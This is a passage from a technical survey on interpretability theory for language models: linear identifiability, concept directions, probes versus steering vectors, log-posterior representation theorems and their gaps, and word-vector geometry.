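log [p(king|x) / p(queen|x)] = β log [p(man|x) / p(woman|x)]

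for some nonzero β that does not depend on x. In the four-word model β is 1. For real text this is a demanding condition. After "Checkmate means that a player has trapped the opponent's", *king* is far more likely than *queen*, but there is no reason for *man* to be correspondingly more likely than *woman*. At best, then, one would expect the differences in a good language model to be approximately parallel.

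This condition does not involve meaning. Marconato and colleagues point out that the difference between the random strings "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te" could be parallel to the difference between two other random strings, as long as the log-odds within each pair rise and fall together. Parallel differences are therefore evidence of a regularity in the predictions, but identifying that regularity as gender requires knowing what the words mean.

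It is also unclear why the pattern is so easy to see. Researchers often plot the vectors along their first two principal components. In an equivalent model, the vectors could vary hugely in the ignored directions, and that variation would dominate the plot and hide the pattern. Since the plots do show parallel differences, Marconato and colleagues infer that the ignored variation is small in practice. They suggest that the chosen vector length may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the architecture and training algorithm may favour some equivalent models over others. If the second explanation is right, the observed patterns depend partly on how developers train models, which no theorem about predictions alone can capture.

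### What each class of transformation leaves open

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that models represent concepts linearly, for example as directions. Yao and colleagues argue that it is a family of hypotheses that differ in which transformations they treat as only changing the description. They require every claim to name this group of transformations, the object the claim is about, the procedure that produces the object, and the property the object is said to have. A claim is stronger if it holds under a larger group of transformations.

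The table below applies this idea to a concept direction. "Open" means the transformations in the class can change the feature, so knowing the vectors up to that class does not determine the feature. A similarity combines a rotation or reflection, a shift and a uniform scaling.

| Class | What it preserves | Sign | Scale | Angle to other concepts | Separate coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map, including curved ones | Which texts have different vectors | Open | Open | Open | Open |
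| Affine | Parallel lines, the dimensions of subspaces, whether a linear probe can read a concept | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Similarity | The above, plus angles and the order of distances | Open | Common scale open, relative scale fixed | Fixed | Open |
| Rigid | The above, plus all distances | Open | Fixed | Fixed | Open |
| Reordering, with separate scaling and shifting of coordinates | What each coordinate tracks | Open | Open | Open, except that the axes stay at right angles | Fixed, in unknown position |
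| Signed permutation | What each coordinate tracks, and all distances | Open | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, in unknown position |

The linear identifiability theorem places language models in the affine row. Under an affine map, the line along which a concept varies stays straight. A curved map could bend that line, so a linear probe that worked in one model might fail in another.

The sign is undetermined in every row because every class contains reflections. This is a minor problem for a language model, since the vocabulary labels the token vectors and we can check which end of the gender direction is nearer to *king* than to *queen*. Scale is also partly recoverable. Affine maps preserve the ratio of two lengths along the same direction, so the length of the step from *man* to *woman* relative to the step from *king* to *queen* is the same in all equivalent models that satisfy the diversity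 condition. But whether the gender step is longer than the royalty step can differ between these models.

The fitting procedure can also narrow the group of transformations. Probes are often fitted with a penalty on the squared size of their weights. Linear maps can change that size, so the same penalty can produce probes that make different errors in two equivalent models. Sparse autoencoders minimise the squared distance between the original and reconstructed vectors, which only rigid transformations preserve in general. Their dictionary entries have a separate ambiguity, because the entries can be mixed if their coefficients change to compensate. A penalty that favours few active entries reduces this freedom to signed permutations, according to Yao and colleagues, though it doesn't generally remove every ambiguity.

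### Why a probe is not a steering vector

Researchers add a steering vector to a model's internal vectors to change its output. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the steering vector v is the average difference between Italian and English context vectors, and adding it to the vector for "The king sits on the" changes the most likely next word from *throne* to *trono*. Yao and colleagues show that a steering vector and a linear probe for the same concept change differently under a change of coordinates, although both are lists of d numbers and researchers often treat them as interchangeable. If every context vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix A, the steering vector v becomes Av because it is a difference between context vectors. A probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw because it has to give the same scores as before on the new context vectors.

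In the first four-word model, the gender probe and the gender steering vector are both (1, 0). In the second model the steering vector is still (1, 0), but the probe is (1, −1), at an angle of 45 degrees to it. Using one in place of the other now has side effects:

| Vector added to the second model's context vector | Change in log-odds, male against female | Change in log-odds, royal against common | Likeliest word afterwards |
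|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector (1, 0) | +2 | 0 | king (0.72) |
| Probe weights (1, −1) | +4 | −2 | man (0.73) |

Adding the probe weights makes the output more male, as intended, but also less royal. An experimenter might conclude from this that gender and royalty are entangled in the model, when the cause is using a probe as a steering vector.

No general rule for converting probes into steering vectors works in every coordinate system. If such a rule existed, we could apply it to the royalty probe (0, 1). The matrix A leaves this probe unchanged, so it must also leave the resulting steering vector unchanged, and the only vectors A leaves unchanged have the form (c, 0). Doubling the first coordinate of every context vector also leaves the probe unchanged, but it turns (c, 0) into (2c, 0), so c must be zero and the rule can only return the zero vector.

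An inner product, a rule that fixes lengths and angles, makes conversion possible. It could be the ordinary dot product of the model's own coordinates or the causal inner product, which makes concepts that can vary separately perpendicular. The cosine between any two concept directions depends on this choice. Yao and colleagues find that comparing a probe's direction with a steering vector's makes sense if only similarity transformations count as changes of description, and that using the probe weights themselves as a steering vector requires the narrower class of rigid transformations.

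A probe w can be applied to a steering vector v without choosing an inner product. The result, w·v, is the amount by which steering changes the probe's score, and it is the same in all equivalent models because (A⁻ᵀw)·(Av) = w·v. In both four-word models, steering gender changes the gender score by 1 and leaves the royalty score unchanged. To test whether two concepts are separate, it is therefore more informative to measure how steering one changes the other's probe score than to compute the cosine between their probes.

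A single study can use the same vector in different ways. Yao and colleagues give the example of work by Arditi and colleagues on how chat models refuse requests, which takes the average difference between two groups of internal vectors. When the experimenters add this difference to the model's vectors, its length affects the outcome. When they instead remove the component of the model's vectors along it, only its direction matters. Both interventions worked, but because only the first result depends on the vector's length, together they support the claim of a single refusal direction less directly than they seem to.

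### Geometry that belongs to one trained model

The same cancellation occurs in a transformer's attention layers, where the dot product of a query vector and a key vector determines how much one position draws on another. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product unchanged but can change the cosine between two keys. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory on long texts, uses these cosines to decide which tokens to discard, so two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works well, but they object to explaining its success by a geometry that the model's function does not determine. Rotary position encoding, a common way of marking word order, restricts which matrices leave the dot products unchanged but does not remove the problem.

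Developers deploy one particular set of weights, and Yao and colleagues accept that its angles and lengths are facts about that model even if an equivalent model has different ones. A steering vector tuned on one model can work on that model regardless of what happens in others. But a broader claim, such as that language models in general keep gender and royalty at right angles, requires showing that the angle is stable across random seeds and training runs. McCann's comparison of nine copies of Pythia-70m provides some evidence of this kind, since a rotation accounted for most of the difference between the copies and rotations preserve angles. Such evidence supports a claim about a training procedure, and researchers would have to collect it again for a different architecture or a much larger model.

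## Choosing a model of how concepts generate text

The theorems in the previous section compare one model with another and don't involve concepts such as gender. To show that context vectors match a concept variable, a theorist also has to make an assumption about how concepts generate text. The resulting theorem's guarantees depend on this assumption.

### What the process has to specify

Concept variables can be discrete or continuous. Topic and language fall into categories, while the strength of a feeling varies by degrees. The mapping from concepts to text can be invertible, so that every concept can be recovered from the text, or it can lose information. Liu and colleagues argue that it loses information, since several mixtures of emotions could lead to "This is amazing!" and a speaker's intention may not be recoverable from the words. The concepts can also be independent of each other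 or not. Independence makes identification much easier, but it is doubtful for concepts in language.

The table compares three recent models. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the third, in which the written steps of a solution result from hidden choices, such as which operation to apply next.

| Theory | Concept variables | From concepts to data | Dependence between concepts | What is identifiable |
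|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Discrete | May lose information | Any | A linear function of the log posteriors of all combinations of concept values |
| Rajendran and colleagues | Continuous | Invertible and smooth | Any | Chosen concepts, up to order, scale and shift |
| Kong and colleagues | Discrete, in a hierarchy | Different choices must leave different signs in the text | Through the hierarchy | The hidden choices, up to the names of their values |

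Liu and colleagues write the probability of a context x followed by a token y as

p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x|c) p(y|c) p(c)

where c is a configuration, meaning one value for every concept variable. The equation also contains a less obvious assumption. Once c is known, the context gives no further information about the next token, so c must include everything in the context that affects what comes next. If a text ends in "Los", the next word is probably "Angeles", and "the last word was Los" therefore has to be part of c. Liu and colleagues call the variables human-interpretable, but the equation needs many that nobody would ordinarily call concepts.

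### From hidden concepts to the context vector

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. For any configuration c that is possible given the context and the token,

p(y|x) = p(y|c) p(c|x) / p(c|x,y)

The left-hand side is the same whichever c we choose. We can therefore take logarithms and average the right-hand side over configurations with any weights we like. Liu and colleagues use p(c|y), the probability of each configuration given only the token:

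log p(y|x) = Σ_c p(c|y) log p(c|x) + b_y − h_y(x)

Here b_y is the average of log p(y|c), which does not depend on the context, and h_y(x) is the average of log p(c|x,y), which does. A language model that predicts perfectly has the same log probability, equal to f(x)·g(y) minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Subtracting the equation for a reference token y₀ removes the denominator:

f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] = Σ_c [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x) + (b_y − b_y₀) − (h_y(x) − h_y₀(x))

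Under the diversity condition, we can again choose d tokens whose differences from y₀ form the columns of an invertible matrix G. Let ℓ(x) be the list of log posteriors, log p(c|x), with one entry for every configuration, and let D be the matrix whose rows are the differences p(c|y) − p(c|y₀). Solving for the context vector gives

f(x) = A ℓ(x) + b − e(x), with A = (Gᵀ)⁻¹D

The constant b collects the b_y terms, and the error e(x) collects the h_y terms. Liu and colleagues' main result is that e(x) is negligible under certain conditions, so f(x) ≈ A ℓ(x) + b.

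In the four-word vocabulary the error is zero, because each word determines the whole configuration. For that configuration, p(c|x,y) is 1 and its logarithm is 0. With *woman* as the reference, the first coordinate of the context vector is ½[log p(man|x) − log p(woman|x)], and the second is ½[log p(queen|x) − log p(woman|x)]. With the first section's probabilities of 0.237 for *man*, 0.032 for *woman* and 0.087 for *queen*, these formulas recover the context vector (1, 0.5).

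### When the error is small

Liu and colleagues measure how much the text hides with

ε = 1 − max_c p(c|x,y)

which is zero if the context and the next token together reveal every concept. They conclude that the error vanishes when ε is zero. But h_y(x) averages over every configuration that is compatible with the token alone, including those that the context rules out, and the logarithm of a zero probability is minus infinity. If the log posteriors in ℓ(x) are all finite, ε can be zero only when the token by itself reveals the whole configuration. The exact result therefore needs the assumption that Jiang and colleagues make in their binary model and that Liu and colleagues set out to avoid.

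A small ε is not enough either. Suppose the only concept is whether a text is about sport or politics, both equally common, and the next word is either *team* or *vote*. *Team* follows 90 per cent of the time in texts about sport and 10 per cent in texts about politics. Without its error term, the linear formula predicts that the log-odds of *team* against *vote* are 0.8 times the log-odds of sport against politics.

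| Posterior probability of sport | Actual log-odds of *team* against *vote* | Linear formula without the error term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 2.11 | 3.68 |
| 0.999 | 2.19 | 5.53 |

The actual log-odds can never exceed 2.20, because even in a text that is certainly about sport, *team* is only nine times as likely as *vote*. The log posterior has no such limit, so the error grows as the context becomes clearer and ε shrinks towards zero. The log-odds are still positive whenever sport is the more likely topic, so a linear probe on the context vector could classify every text correctly even though the vector is far from a linear function of the log posterior.

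Liu and colleagues add two conditions to control the error. The first concerns the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. For the d + 1 tokens in the diversity condition, it requires

½ Σ_c |p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)| = o(1/|log ε|)

so the distance must shrink faster than 1/|log ε| as ε goes to zero. When ε is 0.01, for example, 1/|log ε| is about 0.22, and the distance has to be well below that. Liu and colleagues find this plausible because a token usually depends on only a few concepts, while each concept can lead to many tokens.

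However, a difference in one concept is enough to make the distance large. If 95 per cent of uses of *king* but only 5 per cent of uses of *queen* refer to a male, the distance between the two tokens is at least 0.9, no matter how many other concepts they share. In the four-word vocabulary, the linear formula is exact even though the distance between any two tokens is 1, the maximum.

The second condition, called coverage, requires that |log p(c|x,y) − log p(c|x,y₀)| be at most δ for every configuration, where δ also goes to zero. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of y against y₀ must then be within δ of log p(y|c) − log p(y₀|c), which does not depend on the context, so the log-odds after any two texts differ by at most 2δ. If the log-odds of *king* against *queen* are 2 after one text and 0.4 after another, δ must be at least 0.8.

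As a result, the error becomes small only for tokens whose relative probability hardly depends on the context, a limitation Liu and colleagues do not discuss. Such tokens also carry hardly any information about concepts. Choosing the d + 1 tokens from among near-synonyms and leaving out words like *king* and *queen* does not solve the problem. The differences between the chosen tokens' vectors must span the whole vector space, so the log-odds of *king* against *queen* are a weighted sum of the log-odds between the chosen tokens. If those log-odds barely change from one text to another, the weights have to be very large, and they magnify the error along with the signal. The proof bounds the size of the error but not its size relative to the signal.

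Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the total variation condition is hard to verify. As a rough check, they trained linear probes for 27 concepts on real models and rescaled the 27 probabilities to add up to one. They estimated distances of up to 0.294 and an ε of 0.747, and the product of the distance and |log ε| never exceeded 0.086. The product is small mainly because ε is far from zero. With an ε of 0.01, the largest distance would give a product of 1.35. The rescaling also treats the concepts as mutually exclusive, although a word can be French, plural and lower-case at once, and this makes ε large almost automatically.

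### What the simulations tested

Liu and colleagues tested recovery directly on artificial data, where the true concepts are known. In the first simulation, three binary concepts formed a chain in which each influenced the next, with probabilities drawn at random between 0.2 and 0.8. They encoded each of the eight configurations as a list of eight binary digits, then shuffled the lists in different ways to make up to 24 observable variables. They trained a network with three layers of 256 units to predict one hidden variable from the others, then tested whether logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, could recover the concepts from the network's vectors.

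Accuracy rose with the number of observable variables, which Liu and colleagues expected because more variables provide more information about the concepts. A second simulation used four to eight concepts with randomly generated dependencies, averaging one, two or three links per concept. The concepts remained linearly readable across these structures. Liu and colleagues ran every setting five times and report the accuracies only in graphs.

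These results show that a network trained only on prediction can make hidden, dependent concepts linearly readable. They are weaker evidence for the log-posterior formula, since the sport and politics example has a large error despite perfect linear classification. The first simulation also falls outside the theorem, because the diversity condition requires at least 257 different outcomes for a vector of 256 numbers, and 24 binary variables have at most 48 values in total.

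### Why the posterior cannot be read back

In their ICLR 2026 conference abstract, Liu and colleagues say that the representations match the log posteriors up to an invertible linear transformation, but in the abstract of the full paper they say only "linear". The difference matters because, if the error really is negligible, an invertible transformation would let us compute the posterior from the context vector.

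The matrix A has one column for every configuration of the concepts. The 27 binary concepts in Liu and colleagues' experiments have 2²⁷, or about 134 million, configurations, while the context vectors of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model have 4,096 numbers. With these sizes, A would have far more columns than rows, so it would have no inverse, and many different changes to the log posteriors would leave the context vector the same. A vector of 4,096 numbers is long enough for the configurations of at most 12 binary concepts.

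*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier version of the theorem, which avoided this problem by assuming that there are as many suitable tokens as configurations and that the square matrix of posterior differences is invertible. That matrix cannot be invertible, because each difference between two probability distributions sums to zero, so multiplying the matrix by the log posteriors gives the same result if the same number is added to all of them. Dropping one configuration would fix this, but the vectors would still need about as many dimensions as there are configurations.

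In the four-word model, we could calculate the posterior from two numbers, even though a distribution over four configurations has three degrees of freedom. This worked because the token vectors make gender and royalty independent given any context, so p(king|x) p(woman|x) always equals p(queen|x) p(man|x). As a result, no context vector in that model can represent "The prize went to either the king or the woman, and the winner was the ...", where *king* and *woman* each have a probability of about one half. Recovering the posterior of a trained model would likewise need some restriction on which posteriors can occur. The theorem includes no such restriction, so it supports the claim that the context vector summarizes the posterior, but not that the posterior can be recovered from it.

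### Two descriptions of the same four words

Even a perfectly recovered posterior would not tell us which concepts produced the text. We have described the four words by gender and royalty. We could instead use gender and a variable called *match*, which is "yes" for a royal male or a common female and "no" otherwise:

| Word | Gender | Royalty | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | male | royal | yes |
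| queen | female | royal | no |
| man | male | common | no |
| woman | female | common | yes |

Gender and match identify each word just as well as gender and royalty do. Changing the description renames the four configurations but leaves their posteriors, the matrix A and every quantity in the conditions unchanged. The theorem of Liu and colleagues therefore holds for both descriptions or for neither. Its conclusion is about joint configurations and gives no reason to choose royalty over match as a concept.

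Assuming that concepts are independent sometimes rules out the second description. If half of the words are male and one in ten is royal, independently of gender, then match is "yes" for 10 per cent of the male words and 90 per cent of the female words. Match therefore depends on gender, which violates the assumption. But if royal and common words are equally frequent, match is also independent of gender, and the assumption rules out neither description. Liu and colleagues allow any dependence between concepts, so they cannot use this assumption.

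Requiring concepts to be linearly readable distinguishes between the descriptions in this example. Match is an exclusive-or of the other two variables, so its "yes" words, *king* (1, 1) and *woman* (−1, −1), lie at opposite corners of the square. To read match, a linear score w·g + k would have to be positive for these two words and negative for *queen* (−1, 1) and *man* (1, −1). The scores in each pair add up to 2k because their vectors cancel, so k would have to be both positive and negative. No linear classifier can therefore read match from these vectors, although linear classifiers can read gender and royalty.

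This preference depends on both the text and the words. If the text contains sentences like the one about the prize, a good model needs a third coordinate, which could be 1 for *king* and *woman* and −1 for *queen* and *man*. Match is then as easy to read as gender. A successful linear probe would show that the information is available, but a probe would succeed on all three variables, and any two of them would describe the vocabulary completely.

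### Choosing the concepts in advance

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, avoid part of this problem by identifying only concepts that someone has already picked out. They assume continuous hidden variables z and data x = F(z), where F is differentiable and one-to-one. A simple concept is a direction a in the hidden space, and all the data with a given value b of the concept satisfy ⟨a, z⟩ = b, where ⟨a, z⟩ is the dot product. In three dimensions, the values of z that satisfy this equation form a plane. In general, they form an affine subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the origin. A concept such as "small and dark red" combines several simple ones.

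The method needs an ordinary data set and several others filtered by concept. For example, a researcher might collect pictures of all kinds of objects and then pick out the dark red ones. Because people filter imprecisely, Rajendran and colleagues give each object a weight that falls off smoothly with its distance from the target value:

p_C(z) ∝ p(z) exp(−(⟨a, z⟩ − b)² / 2σ²)

The logarithm of the ratio between the filtered and ordinary distributions is a quadratic function of ⟨a, z⟩. Any other model that fits all the data sets must give the same ratio for every picture, and comparing these ratios across data sets determines the concept values up to order, scale and shift. This requires that the data sets vary enough in their concepts and target values, and that for every two concepts some data set filters on the first but not the second.

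Identifying n simple concepts typically takes n + 2 data sets, regardless of the number of hidden variables. Five concepts in a hidden space of 1,000 dimensions would therefore need seven data sets. Rajendran and colleagues estimate that earlier methods, which recover the full set of causes, would need about 1,000. On artificial data with a nonlinear F, the average correlation between recovered and true values was 0.96 for two concepts in three dimensions and 0.87 for four concepts in eight.

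The people who filter the data now choose between royalty and match, because the method searches for whichever concept they use to select texts. This is a reasonable way to define the target, but the result cannot then show that the chosen concept is more natural than the alternatives.

The theorem is also difficult to apply to language models. A continuous space has more points than there are finite texts, so no function can send every point to a different text. For language models, Rajendran and colleagues assumed, citing earlier experiments, that training had already produced vectors that represent truth linearly. They built a method for steering a 7-billion-parameter Llama model towards true answers, which raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 25.7 to 29.5 per cent, compared with 28.8 per cent for the best earlier steering method they tried. The improvement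 suggests that the assumption is useful, but it is too small to be much evidence for or against the theorem's conditions.

### Unmixing single concepts

To tell whether a text is about a woman, we need the posterior of gender alone. We can get p(female|x) by summing the joint posteriors over all configurations with a female. But the logarithm of a sum is not a linear function of the logarithms of its parts, so in general no linear operation on the joint log posteriors gives the log posterior of one concept. Liu and colleagues point this out in the 2026 paper and propose Concept Component Analysis (ConCA) as a solution.

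Their new theorem replaces the long list of configurations with a much shorter one that contains only the log posteriors of single concepts:

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c₁|x); log p(c₂|x); ...] + b

For 27 binary concepts, A now has 54 columns, two per concept. The theorem keeps the diversity and total variation conditions, and also requires the context to determine every concept almost completely. The concepts are then nearly independent given the context, because little uncertainty remains for them to share. This makes the joint posterior roughly the product of the single posteriors, and its logarithm roughly the sum of their logarithms.

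This condition is stricter than requiring a small ε, because a small ε allows the next token to help reveal the concepts. It excludes sentences such as "The ruler of the kingdom is a ...", where gender is still open. The theorem is about logarithms, and the step from probabilities to logarithms is also unsafe. Suppose a context gives *king* a probability of 0.98, *woman* 0.01, and *queen* and *man* 0.005 each. The probabilities of female and of common are both 0.015, so their product is 0.000225, while the true probability of *woman* is 0.01. These two values differ by less than 0.01, but their natural logarithms are −8.4 and −4.6.

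The proof has a further problem. To show that the error disappears, Liu and colleagues prove that the sum

Σ_c [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x)

goes to zero. This sum is the signal from the earlier derivation, the part of the log-odds that carries information about the concepts. (The error contains log p(c|x,y) instead.) If the sum does go to zero, so does the part of the formula that was supposed to represent the concepts.

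The theorem also can't be used to choose between royalty and match, because renaming the configurations doesn't affect its conditions. In the four-word model, the context vector is an exact linear function of the log posteriors of gender and royalty, but not of those of gender and match. Something other than the theorem's conditions must explain this difference.

ConCA may still be useful even if the theorem behind it is weak. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns a dictionary, here of 32,768 features. A typical sparse autoencoder sets negative feature values to zero and favours features that are zero most of the time. In ConCA, each feature is supposed to be a log posterior, which is zero when the concept is certainly present. Liu and colleagues therefore do not set negative values to zero, and they apply the preference for small values to a smooth approximation of each feature's exponential,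 which is closer to a probability. They acknowledge that several sparse solutions may fit equally well and that some may capture noise.

They trained ConCA and three kinds of sparse autoencoder on last-layer vectors for 200 million tokens of text, using Pythia models of three sizes, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. For each of the 27 concepts, they measured the correlation between the best-matching feature and the output of a linear probe trained on labeled word pairs. The best version of ConCA reached average correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for the sparse autoencoders, although one autoencoder reconstructed the vectors more accurately.

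Choosing the best of 32,768 features inflates these correlations, especially for concepts with few examples. In the 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues scored sparse autoencoders similarly, and the highest correlation on each Pythia model, between 0.97 and 0.995, was for possessive pronouns, which had only four word pairs. Over those eight words, the best of 32,768 random features would reach about 0.97 by chance. Choosing the best feature probably also favours ConCA, and may explain part of its advantage, because ConCA has more features to choose from. All of its features can vary, whereas one of the rival autoencoders activates only 32 features per word, and so at most 3,200 across 100 words.

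Liu and colleagues also used the features to train classifiers on 113 data sets with 4 to 128 examples each. ConCA often did better than the sparse autoencoders, but the differences were not statistically significant. ConCA did better in nearly all cases on eight further data sets that tested the classifiers on altered text, such as translations or passages with changed names. These results suggest that ConCA's features are at least as useful as those of sparse autoencoders. They are not evidence that ConCA's features are log posteriors, since a feature can support a good classifier without being one.

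## Explaining why a concept appears as a direction

In the four-word model, a linear probe can recover gender and royalty but not a third variable, *match*. This variable is "yes" for *king* and *woman* and "no" for *queen* and *man*. The log-posterior theorem applies equally to all three variables, so it does not explain the difference. Researchers have attributed concept directions to regular log-odds in text, to the way gradient descent finds a solution, and to hidden variables that help a model predict later text.

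A decomposition that Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, apply to a model's internal vectors makes the question precise. Let a be 1 for male words and −1 for female words, and let b be 1 for royal words and −1 for common words. After subtracting their average, any four token vectors have the form

a V_gender + b V_royal + ab V_match

The product ab is 1 for *king* and *woman* and −1 for *queen* and *man*, so V_match is the part of the vectors that represents match. The two gender differences are

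*king* − *queen* = 2V_gender + 2V_match

*man* − *woman* = 2V_gender − 2V_match

The two differences are equal only if V_match is zero. If V_match is perpendicular to V_gender and half as long, the cosine between the differences is 0.6.

This cosine affects how well a probe generalises. Suppose we train a gender probe on royal words and test it on common words, and male and female words are four standard deviations apart. Yang and colleagues' approximate formula gives an error rate of about 2 per cent if the cosine is 1 and 12 per cent if it is 0.6. To explain why gender appears as a single direction, we therefore have to explain why V_match is small.

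### Regular log-odds

For any text x, the log-odds of *king* against *queen* minus the log-odds of *man* against *woman* equals 4V_match·f(x). If the two log-odds are equal after every text, and the context vectors f(x) span the whole space, V_match must be zero. Equal log-odds are the simplest case of Marconato and colleagues' condition that the two log-odds stay in a fixed ratio.

Jiang and colleagues give a reason why the log-odds might agree. If gender is independent of every other concept, then every context that leaves gender open gives male and female the same odds. Suppose that these log-odds are 0.4, and that two such contexts have the vectors (0.2, 3), which suggests a royal word, and (0.2, −3), which suggests a common one. A gender difference (p, q) must satisfy

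0.2p + 3q = 0.4

0.2p − 3q = 0.4

The only solution is (2, 0), so *king* minus *queen* and *man* minus *woman* must both equal (2, 0).

The theorem excludes contexts that determine the next word's gender. In Jiang and colleagues' model, these contexts give words of the wrong gender a probability of exactly zero, so the log-odds are infinite. The theorem therefore covers only the part of each token difference that lies in the span of the remaining context vectors. If male and female words are equally common, the log-odds in the remaining contexts are all zero, so that part of the difference is also zero and the theorem doesn't determine any direction.

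The step from independence to equal log-odds also has a gap. In this model, a context that fixes royalty as "royal" gives both *man* and *woman* a probability of zero, which leaves their true ratio undefined. The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that the trained model still gives them the right ratio. In real text, *man* has a small probability after the ruler sentence, but a wrong ratio between two very unlikely words hardly raises the loss.

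Jiang and colleagues extend the theorem to dependent concepts using a Markov random field, a network in which each concept depends directly only on its neighbours. If gender has k neighbours, the relevant parts of the gender differences lie in a subspace of at most 2ᵏ dimensions. This subspace is a line if gender has no neighbours, but it can have up to 1,024 dimensions if gender has ten. Regular log-odds alone therefore do not guarantee a single direction when concepts depend on each other as much as they probably do in language.

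### The same argument for word vectors

This explanation is older than large language models. Word2vec, from 2013, learns one vector for each word from the words that occur near it. As *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) recounts, Levy and Goldberg (2014) connected these vectors to the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of word pairs. PMI is the logarithm of how many times more often than chance two words occur near each other. If the dot product of any two word vectors equals the PMI of the words, then for any other word z

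(w_king − w_queen)·w_z = log [p(z|king) / p(z|queen)]

Here p(z|king) is the probability of finding z near *king*. This is the log-odds argument again, with neighbouring words in place of contexts. If *man* and *woman* give the same ratio for every z, the two differences are equal and the four words form a parallelogram.

Earlier theories needed further assumptions to get this result. According to *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025), several simply assumed that the ratios are equal. Arora and colleagues (2016) described text as a random walk through a space of meanings that looks the same in every direction. Korchinski and colleagues object that this symmetry would make all the important eigenvalues of the PMI matrix equal, whereas the real ones vary widely. Allen and Hospedales (2019) explained the result using sets of words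 that together paraphrase a single word. Jiang and colleagues consider this explanation somewhat unrealistic because of its uniformity assumption.

Korchinski and colleagues derive the equal ratios from a model in which every word has a list of binary attributes, and each attribute independently multiplies the probability that two words occur together. For example, suppose that sharing a gender multiplies this probability by 1.5 and differing in gender multiplies it by 0.5, while the factors for royalty are 1.8 and 0.2. The table shows how often each pair occurs together, as a multiple of the rate expected by chance.

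| Nearby word | With *king* | With *queen* | With *man* | With *woman* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| queen | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| man | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| woman | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

In every row, the *king* and *queen* entries have the same ratio as the *man* and *woman* entries, either 3 or 1/3, so the differences in PMI are equal too. The differences between the raw numbers are not equal; in the first row, they are 1.8 and 0.2. Taking logarithms turns the product of the gender and royalty factors into a sum with no term for match.

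The result is exact for the PMI matrix, no matter how strong each attribute is. Korchinski and colleagues tested 19,544 analogies on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Vectors built from the logarithms of the ratios completed more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios, and they stayed accurate as they were given more dimensions.

Analogy accuracy also barely fell when Korchinski and colleagues set the matrix entries for all pairs like *king* and *queen* to zero, although these entries seem to matter most. In a model with eight attributes and 256 words, this changes only 256 of the 65,536 entries. The gender direction depends on how the whole vocabulary co-occurs with male and female words, so the entries for pairs like *king* and *queen* contribute very little to it.

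Training word2vec can produce vectors similar to those derived from PMI, even though it never computes PMI explicitly. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) exactly solved the training of a close approximation to word2vec and found that it learns one linear subspace at a time. The final vectors represent the strongest patterns in a matrix close to PMI. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that large language models also learn simple word correlations before more complex ones, so the same statistics may shape their vectors. Similar statistics arrange the months in a circle, so the resulting shape is not always a line.

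The assumption that attributes are independent is a strong one. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fit words with several meanings, such as *bank*, or attributes arranged in hierarchies. Success on real analogies also varies. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, another word-vector method, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test but under 30 per cent in a larger one.

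### How gradient descent could align the differences

Jiang and colleagues' main explanation, which does not require the concepts to be independent, relies on the contexts that the log-odds theorem leaves out, in which one gender has a probability of zero. Matching that zero would require infinite log-odds, so training can always lower the loss by moving the vectors further.

Take one context vector, f_male, that settles only that the next word is male, and another, f_female, that settles only that it is female. Let Δ be the difference between the token vectors of a counterfactual pair such as *king* and *queen*. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem with the simplified loss

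exp(−Δ·f_male) + exp(Δ·f_female)

The loss is small when Δ·f_male is large and positive and Δ·f_female is large and negative. This makes Δ the weights of a linear classifier that separates the two context vectors. If the context vectors are held fixed, a known theorem implies that gradient descent turns Δ towards the classifier with the widest margin. *King* minus *queen* and *man* minus *woman* must separate the same two context vectors, so they turn towards the same direction.

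A small example shows how slowly this can happen. Let f_male be (1, 0) and f_female be (−1, 0), and start the two token differences in opposite directions, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Gradient descent increases the first coordinate of both and leaves the second unchanged. After 10,000 steps of size 0.1, the differences are about (7.6, 1) and (7.6, −1), and their cosine is 0.97. Raising it to 0.99 takes about 6.7 million steps, because the first coordinate grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

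In real text, the context rarely makes a word impossible. If about one word in 150 has the unexpected gender, the log-odds only rise to 5. The first coordinate then stops at 5 and the cosine at 0.92, however long training continues. Jiang and colleagues' limit of perfectly parallel differences therefore requires some probabilities to be exactly zero.

When gradient descent trains the context vectors too, the difference f_male − f_female also turns towards the token differences. A simpler case with two vectors u and v and the loss exp(−u·v) shows why. Each step adds a little of v to u and the same fraction of u to v. This stretches u + v and shrinks u − v, so u and v end up pointing the same way. The proof for the full classification problem assumes that all the vectors start at right angles to each other with suitable lengths, which is roughly true of random vectors in many dimensions.

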